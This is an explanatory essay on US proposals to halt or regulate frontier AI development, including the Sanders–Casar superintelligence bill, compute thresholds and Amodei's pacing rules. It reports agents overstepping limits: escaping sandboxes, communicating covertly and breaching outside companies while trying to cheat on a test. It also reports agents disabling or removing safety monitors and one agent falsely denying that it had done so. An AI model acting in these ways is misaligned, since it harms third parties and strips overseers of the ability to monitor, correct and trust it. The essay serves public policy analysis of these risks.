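# Whether the law should halt advanced AI research, and what Congress could demand from its developers

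## How the question reached Congress

A legal halt to advanced AI research is a statute that forbids companies to develop AI systems beyond some level of capability, either temporarily or permanently. Campaigners argued for one in open letters from 2023 onwards. In September 2026 two members of Congress proposed one in a bill. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each admitted that AI systems under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. The admissions also raised the question of what Congress can require developers to disclose about how their systems behave without human direction and whether the safeguards work. Congress can pursue that question without a new statute.

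### The systems and the vocabulary

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while older AI programs each did one job. Few companies can afford to build frontier models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI.

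A developer makes such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside the model. They first adjust the numbers so that the model predicts text well and later, through a method called reinforcement learning, so that it completes tasks in ways that earn a high score. The finished numbers, called the model weights, form a very large file, and whoever holds the file can run the model. A law that stopped only training would therefore leave existing models in use.

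Compute is the amount of calculation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It appeals to lawmakers as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The House bill of 2026 generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, but developers can finish in weeks by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

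An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that works through a task of many steps without a person approving each one. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, so a report of 1,200 agents may describe 1,200 copies of one or two models. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agents' actions can affect. When developers test hacking ability, they also turn off many of the protections in customers' versions to measure what the underlying model can do, which leaves the sandbox as almost the only safeguard.

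Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Part of this is already routine. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that today's frontier models write internal code. Supporters of a halt fear that the process could outpace human oversight and end in superintelligence and loss of control. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

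### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

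According to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had begun two months earlier, in May. During training runs for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release, agents that were meant to work alone and offline found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the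 alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. One unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, accounted for roughly 5%.

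No person told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had set them. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results. Some agents read the board and declined to take part. None of this looks like a plan to escape human control for its own sake, which is the scenario that most alarms supporters of a halt. But a hard test and a misunderstanding of its scoring were enough to lead hundreds of agents through another company's defences.

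OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It said that it monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work but had not done so in these tests, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That last claim deserves some caution because it concerns the late-August system, which was in place after engineers had studied the attack. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) instead emphasized the signals that the company had missed or failed to act on.

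The news prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing, on 23 July, 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, its staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had broken into the live systems of an outside organisation, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

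The tests involved environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The three models involved responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

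Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intend. "Operational failure" fits the open connection, but it fits the four Opus runs less well. The company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but conceded that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

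Meta's case came out through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company during a test, and cited an unnamed source who said that it had also changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August and attributed it to an error by Irregular that had left the model with internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that set-up errors had let Meta's and Anthropic's models out, whereas OpenAI's agents had found their own way out.

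Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular, according to press coverage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Four developers had now reported break-ins. According to the same coverage, Irregular had been involved in incidents at all four, so the cases are not fully independent of one another. However, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's own internal tests.

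More disclosures from OpenAI followed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. By 26 September the company had notified over 100 organisations of what its announcement, as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), called "misaligned agent activity". A notification does not prove a break-in, and the number of organisations notified is weak evidence of how much harm anyone suffered.

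Nobody has a reliable total of incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger, kept by the AI security company Manifold Security, of 59 such incidents publicly reported between July 2025 and September 2026. The ledger cannot include incidents that companies have kept private or not yet found. The median delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days, and companies fully disclosed the root cause in fewer than a quarter of the cases.

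On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring twice that month. On 3 October an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol was working on an internal testing task, under an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat application. It applied the instruction to safety alerts too, and suppressed them. On 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then told the person it was working for that it had not. OpenAI said that the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

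No outside organisation was breached this time, and OpenAI did not rank the cases among its most severe. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had seen several other instances of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", and that it was testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring or had merely followed instructions too zealously. The answer affects the case for a halt, because better monitoring was a large part of what OpenAI had promised in August. That remedy is weaker than it looked if the models tend to evade monitoring, whereas overzealous obedience would be easier to fix.

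### From open letters to bills

The demand for a halt predates all of these incidents. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The leading developers did not stop, and no government imposed the moratorium.

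In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio signed again, and was joined by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In 2023 the signatories had wanted a pause of a fixed minimum length, and had asked companies to act first. The ban proposed in 2025 had conditions for lifting it instead of a date, and covered only superintelligence, so other AI work could continue.

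The most persistent advocate in Congress has been Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. Earlier in 2026, he and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which targeted the buildings rather than the models, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In August, with the first disclosures in the news, he called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, though none of them was obliged to respond. He said they were "losing control" of the technology, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

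On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House a day later. The bill combines the two older demands. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules in place, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also impose criminal penalties, which neither of the earlier texts had proposed. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members had failed to unite even around milder rules.

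### Congress in December 2026

That Congress sits until January. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports. By the following morning they had at least 228 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with some races still open, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*. Bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress lapse, so the Sanders and Casar bill will have to start again. Sanders has said he will revive it in January.

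The cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign, according to NPR, so the result should not be read as a vote for a halt. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, but that does not necessarily mean they want a law to stop it. On the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked her party to make a pause and a superintelligence ban its priority from the first day. Her colleagues have not agreed to do so. The proposals under discussion in early December, some of which have Republican sponsors, range from mandatory incident reports to continuous outside evaluation of frontier models. The Associated Press found no consensus on which of them could make it into a final law.

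President Donald Trump is the larger obstacle. He regards AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. His administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. When asked shortly before the election about losing Congress, he said, "I'll become Mr. Veto", though he added that there would probably be deals at some point. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Based on the November count, Democrats would need the votes of 62 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so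 even a bill Trump was willing to sign would need Republican support.

The executives who ask for regulation have not asked for a halt either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that frontier development should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but in the same essay called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Casar replied within hours that laws were better than blog posts.

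A halt could therefore become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 only if he consents or many Republicans in Congress break with him. But Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers from January, and a committee can open an inquiry, call a witness or demand a company's records without the president's signature.

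## What a legal halt would prohibit, and how it would end

A law halting advanced AI must specify which activity it forbids, how capable a system must be before the law applies, who is exempt, what ends the halt, who enforces it and what the penalties are. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, covers most of this. But the sponsors changed its central definition within three weeks of announcing the bill, and the change might determine whether some models already in use are legal.

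### What the bill would forbid

The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, acquires or distributes it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely progress towards becoming law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

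In practice, the temporary pause would take effect first, because it covers "advanced" AI, which several companies are training now. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. Many companies besides the famous developers could afford a run of that size. If a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the final training run would cost less than $6 million at the chips' top speed, or about $14 million at 40% of that speed. These prices are illustrative and leave out staff and failed experiments. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but a developer that crosses it there only takes on extra duties.

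Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Work below the threshold could continue, which would spare most specialised scientific models. The sponsors' summaries mention no exemption for universities, safety research or the armed forces. The military might still escape the ban, because the sponsors describe a rule that "no person or entity" may build superintelligence, and American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" may be broad enough to cover the Pentagon, but a careful drafter would state explicitly whether it does.

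It is also unclear whether "development" includes testing. OpenAI's agents first got around their isolation in May during training runs, which a pause would presumably have stopped, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Anthropic's and Meta's models entered all happened during tests. A pause that covered testing would have prevented those break-ins too, but it would also forbid the experiments by which developers learn what their models can do. If testing were exempt, companies could keep running the kind of test that led to the break-ins. A workable statute would probably allow testing under stated conditions, such as a connection that an outside party has checked.

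The bill also targets what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described this part as a ban, whereas Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. A ban would make such a system illegal at once instead of leaving officials to decide how to respond. The sponsors seem to intend the ban. In their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt such capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. He told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

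Looking for precursors makes sense because a developer subject only to the main ban might discover that a system was illegal only after building it. But models that nobody calls superintelligent could also show these precursors. The GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor in October also denied having done so, and on a literal reading that makes Astra a system that can deceive humans. OpenAI could reply that deception requires an intention to mislead, and that the agent may have made a false report by mistake. Unless the statute defines "deceive", Astra's legality would depend on how a court interpreted the word.

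### What turns on "match or exceed"

The sponsors have described superintelligence in several ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their plan from 3 September, defines it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. An announcement from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence" and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

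By 23 September, the sponsors' press release described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Cappelletti used the same verb, and Stan's account of the bill text agrees. Every version since 3 September has also covered any system able to disempower humanity, however it compares with people on ordinary tasks.

The word "match" would extend the ban to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that equals human reasoning. Roll Call explains that superintelligence usually means something beyond AGI. OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, so the 3 September wording would make carrying out that mission a federal crime. Under the wording "exceeds", OpenAI could build AGI once the pause ended, with the new department's permission, and would break the law only if it went beyond AGI.

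The other changes matter too. A system that equals people in twenty fields might satisfy "a broad range", but "most domains" implies a count, and there is no agreed list of domains. The phrase about easy modification covers models whose restrictions were added after training, which someone who stole the model weights could try to remove. The release of 23 September omits this phrase. If the statute also omitted it, a company could argue that training an otherwise illegal model to refuse certain requests made it legal.

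The choice of verb could decide whether the ban covers GPT-6 Astra. Under the 3 September wording, prosecutors would only have to show that Astra does as well as people across a broad range of tasks. They could point out that it handles a wider range of subjects than any one person can. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to withdraw the model, and the new department would supervise its destruction. Prosecutors would have a harder case under "exceeds", because equalling people would no longer be enough. OpenAI could also cite the October incidents, in which its agents misread routine coding instructions that a competent engineer would probably have understood.

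Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the model against. A current model would beat an average adult at a great many written tasks, but it would beat the best specialist in each field at far fewer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so if OpenAI declared a model to be AGI, it would come close to admitting that the model "exceeds" human performance. The most likely reading is that "match" covers Astra and "exceeds" does not yet, but OpenAI's lawyers could not guarantee the latter to anyone facing prison.

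### Why a fixed compute threshold erodes

The pause avoids this argument because its threshold is a set amount of calculation, and an inspector can check a developer's estimate against the chips and electricity used. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of calculation through better training methods and data, so a threshold fixed in a statute permits more capable models every year.

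Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a run of *C* operations produces a model that would have needed *C* × *gᵗ* operations at the start. The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The growth rates are illustrative assumptions, and real gains vary by task.

| Years after the law passes | What a run of 10²⁶ operations is worth at 3x a year | What it is worth at 6x a year |
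|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

After two years, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would take 9 or 36 times the limit today. The Sanders and Casar threshold is ten times lower, which would delay this. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster one. Erosion would therefore matter little if the pause lasted six months, but much more for the permanent licensing system that follows if that system used the same threshold.

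Developers can also get around a training threshold without relying on general progress. They can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. They can also let a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep pace with gains in efficiency, but as chips became cheaper it would cover more universities and small companies. The law could instead let officials revise the definition. S. 2938, a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, starts at 10²⁶ operations and lets the Secretary of Energy write an alternative definition, subject to Congress's approval, according to the unofficial summary on Congress Docket. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that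 Congress can change legal rights only through measures that go to the president, so a revision under Hawley's procedure could take as long as an ordinary bill. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation, which is quicker but gives officials more power over what companies may do.

### What would end the pause

The pause would begin at once and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan. Neither Stan nor the sponsors' summaries give a date or a maximum length, but one to three years seems plausible based on how long earlier agencies took to set up. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was largely a merger of 22 existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was closer to a fresh start, opened a year after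 Congress created it in July 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. A new AI department would also have to recruit people who understand frontier models, often from companies that pay far more than the government does.

The condition could end the pause too late or too early. Few federal agencies ever fill every post, so on a strict reading of "fully staffed" the pause might never end. Affected companies could sue, since federal courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but a judge cannot write the agency's rules. A president who disliked the pause could appoint loyal officials, have them adopt a few lenient rules, and declare the condition met within months. The bill's supporters want time to make AI safe, but the pause would end once the agency was staffed and had published its rules, even if researchers had learned nothing new about controlling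 AI.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 set a more demanding condition, requiring both scientific agreement on safety and public support. That is closer to what worries supporters of a halt, but it isn't obvious who would decide whether the condition had been met, and a company could reasonably ask how many scientists would have to agree. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the department to certify, before the pause ended, that developers had passed specified tests. Somebody would first have to design tests that a dangerous model could not pass.

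When the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter, Stan reports. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Frontier developers would therefore move from the pause to a licensing system, which could be stricter or looser than the audit, shutdown and waiting-period rules that other lawmakers prefer. The "permanent" ban on superintelligence would remain in force with no expiry date, though any later Congress could repeal it.

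### Who would enforce it, and against whom

The department would have a seat in the cabinet and a board of scientific advisers. Sanders and Casar say its staff would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Tom's Guide reports that the staff could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or put it out of operation. Destroying a model would be harder than switching it off, because officials would have to find every copy of the weights.

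Certain company decision-makers, and people outside any company, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law, so a junior engineer following instructions would probably not be the main target. Recklessness usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The sponsors compare the maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law does set 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but prosecutors have to prove that the person acted wilfully or knowingly, which is harder to show than recklessness. The comparison is also weaker because a nuclear weapon is easier to define than the AI the bill would prohibit.

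Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. This is complicated in practice because American companies normally get their charters from a state, often Delaware, and the federal government does not usually dissolve them. The department could revoke the new federal charters, but companies would receive those only after the pause, so the threat might be weaker during the pause. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. For a company whose main asset is a set of model weights, this could be as serious as dissolution.

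The federal prosecutors who would bring the criminal cases work for the president. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reports. Even if Congress overrode his veto, it could not make his Justice Department prosecute anyone. The penalties would deter companies mainly because a later administration could still prosecute them, since the usual time limit for prosecuting a federal crime is five years.

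### Stopping construction instead of training

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would forbid anyone to start or continue building or upgrading AI data centres, where companies train and run AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill with Sanders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

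The bill has two alternative definitions of such a centre. One covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The other covers any site with a power capacity above 20 megawatts that either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The second definition is easy to verify, because an inspector can see a building and measure its power supply, but it also covers sites that have nothing to do with AI. The Energy Department's El Capitan supercomputer, which the government uses for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so the moratorium would apparently block its upgrades.

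A ban on construction would also do little to stop the activity Sanders most fears. Companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres, and efficiency would keep improving. At an illustrative rate of 3x a year, chips installed on the day the law passed could, two years later, train models that would have required nine times as many chips on that day. The moratorium would limit how many people could use AI and how quickly companies could expand, but OpenAI would still be free to repeat the training runs of May 2026.

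The moratorium sets many more conditions for ending the halt than the superintelligence bill does. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the government approves AI products before release, prevents job losses from AI, and ensures that AI companies share their wealth with the public. The laws would also have to prevent future data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or worsening climate change, require them to create union jobs, deny them subsidies, and let local communities reject them. One of these laws would have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting these conditions, so they are more a political programme than a legal barrier. The halt would continue until Congress acted, which would give its supporters the advantage.

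The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no prison term or fine. It would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The local data-centre measures that voters passed in November 2026 are narrower still and would do very little to halt AI research. Local governments act mostly through their control over land. They can refuse a building or attach conditions to it, but they cannot decide what a company trains in another county, and a developer that meets resistance in one place can look for a site elsewhere. Local votes may slow expansion if enough places follow, and they give residents a say over noise, water and electricity.

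### Whether a halt would survive in court

No American court has ruled on a law like the superintelligence bill, and the closest precedents concern guns, drugs and encryption. The bill's most obvious weakness is vagueness. The Constitution's guarantee of due process invalidates a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they like. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened prison terms for gun offenders with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had failed for years to apply those words consistently.

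"Exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" looks at least as difficult. The government could cite *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice or ask the regulator. The Court also said that a requirement of guilty knowledge can make a vague law fairer, and the bill requires recklessness. But a jury can decide whether an executive ignored a risk only if it knows what the risk was. The prospect of 20 years in prison would also make judges less forgiving of vagueness.

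The pause is the legally clearest part of the bill because it sets a numerical threshold, 10²⁵, but efficiency gains would make that threshold less effective over time. The part that would keep up with the technology is the most open to a vagueness challenge. Congress could address this by having the department publish tests and making it a crime to train or keep a model that exceeds a stated score. There is some precedent in drug law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court allowed Congress to let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, even though people could go to prison as a result.

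Companies would also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected expression. But the court accepted that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A pause on large training runs would regulate what the chips do, regardless of what opinions the model expressed, so judges would probably ask whether the law served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok under a similar test in January 2025, and gave considerable weight to the government's national security concerns.

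A law that stopped researchers from publishing papers about AI methods would be much harder to defend in court. American courts are extremely reluctant to block publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court decided it. The published descriptions of the superintelligence bill do not include a ban on research papers, but they do include a ban on distribution, which could apply to a researcher who posts model weights online. Weights are harder to classify than papers or ordinary source code because people can barely read them and computers can run them immediately, so a court could either uphold or strike down a ban on posting them.

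Developers might also demand compensation for their losses. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking. That ruling would help the government defend a temporary pause on AI training. An order to destroy a finished model that was legal when trained would be easier to challenge. A pause with a clear threshold and a deadline would have a good chance in court, but the permanent ban would need a better definition first.

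### The "national emergency" and the 2027 bill

In a speech on 2 December 2026, Senator Sanders called AI a "national emergency". When a president declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the declaration activates powers that Congress has already written into other laws. A senator's speech has no such effect, so Sanders would still need a statute to stop any training run.

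Even a president who agreed with him would find existing powers poorly suited to imposing a halt. The best-known emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and it mainly lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It would not obviously let the president stop an American company from training a model in Texas. A serious danger would not by itself give him that authority either. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

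Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in 2027. The first version was still in committee in the autumn, Tom's Guide reports. Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, but some people who share their concerns have not backed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said his organisation favoured "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

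When the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could specify which humans a model must outperform and in which tests, and whether companies may keep testing existing models during the pause. They could also set a deadline for the department to publish its first rules and require a vote in Congress if the department misses it, so that neither a vacant office nor a hostile president could determine how long the pause lasts.

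## Rules that slow or check development without halting it

A law can also let companies keep training frontier models but attach conditions, such as an outside test or a delay before the next step. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a company it would bind. In his essay of 30 November, he called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that ties gains in capability to gains in safety. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls this an early outline. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026).

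### Assessments, tests and thresholds

Under the risk-assessment rule, a developer would have to examine a model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to report serious incidents, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. An unreleased model accounted for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, so a duty that began only at public release would not have covered that model.

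A company could satisfy such a rule only on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document for that law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Amodei wants outsiders to audit the reports. Auditors can compare a report with the company's records, but they can object to an omission only if the law specifies what the report must contain.

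The testing rule is stronger. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, which would amount to a halt for that model. Mowshowitz objects that the major developers already test their models, so a legal duty to test changes little unless failing has consequences. Much would depend on how the statute defined "unacceptable", because under a loose definition an official blocking a product worth billions of dollars would have to rely on a contested judgement and defend it in court.

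It would also matter who hired the private testers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A regulator could avoid the same conflict of interest by assigning testers to companies and paying the testers from a fee charged to all the companies.

Under Amodei's last principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond a threshold until their safety measures had improved to match. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to caps on computing power and mentions the federal testing body CAISSI as a possible agency, but does not propose specific threshold values. Thresholds based on measured ability would not erode as a fixed compute threshold does, but a developer cannot measure a model's abilities until at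 least part of the training is over. A regulator who wanted to block training would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models or order tests at intervals during the run. Interval tests would detect that a model had crossed the threshold only after its weights already existed.

### Embedded evaluators

The other rules depend on someone outside the company knowing what happens inside. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside experts ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

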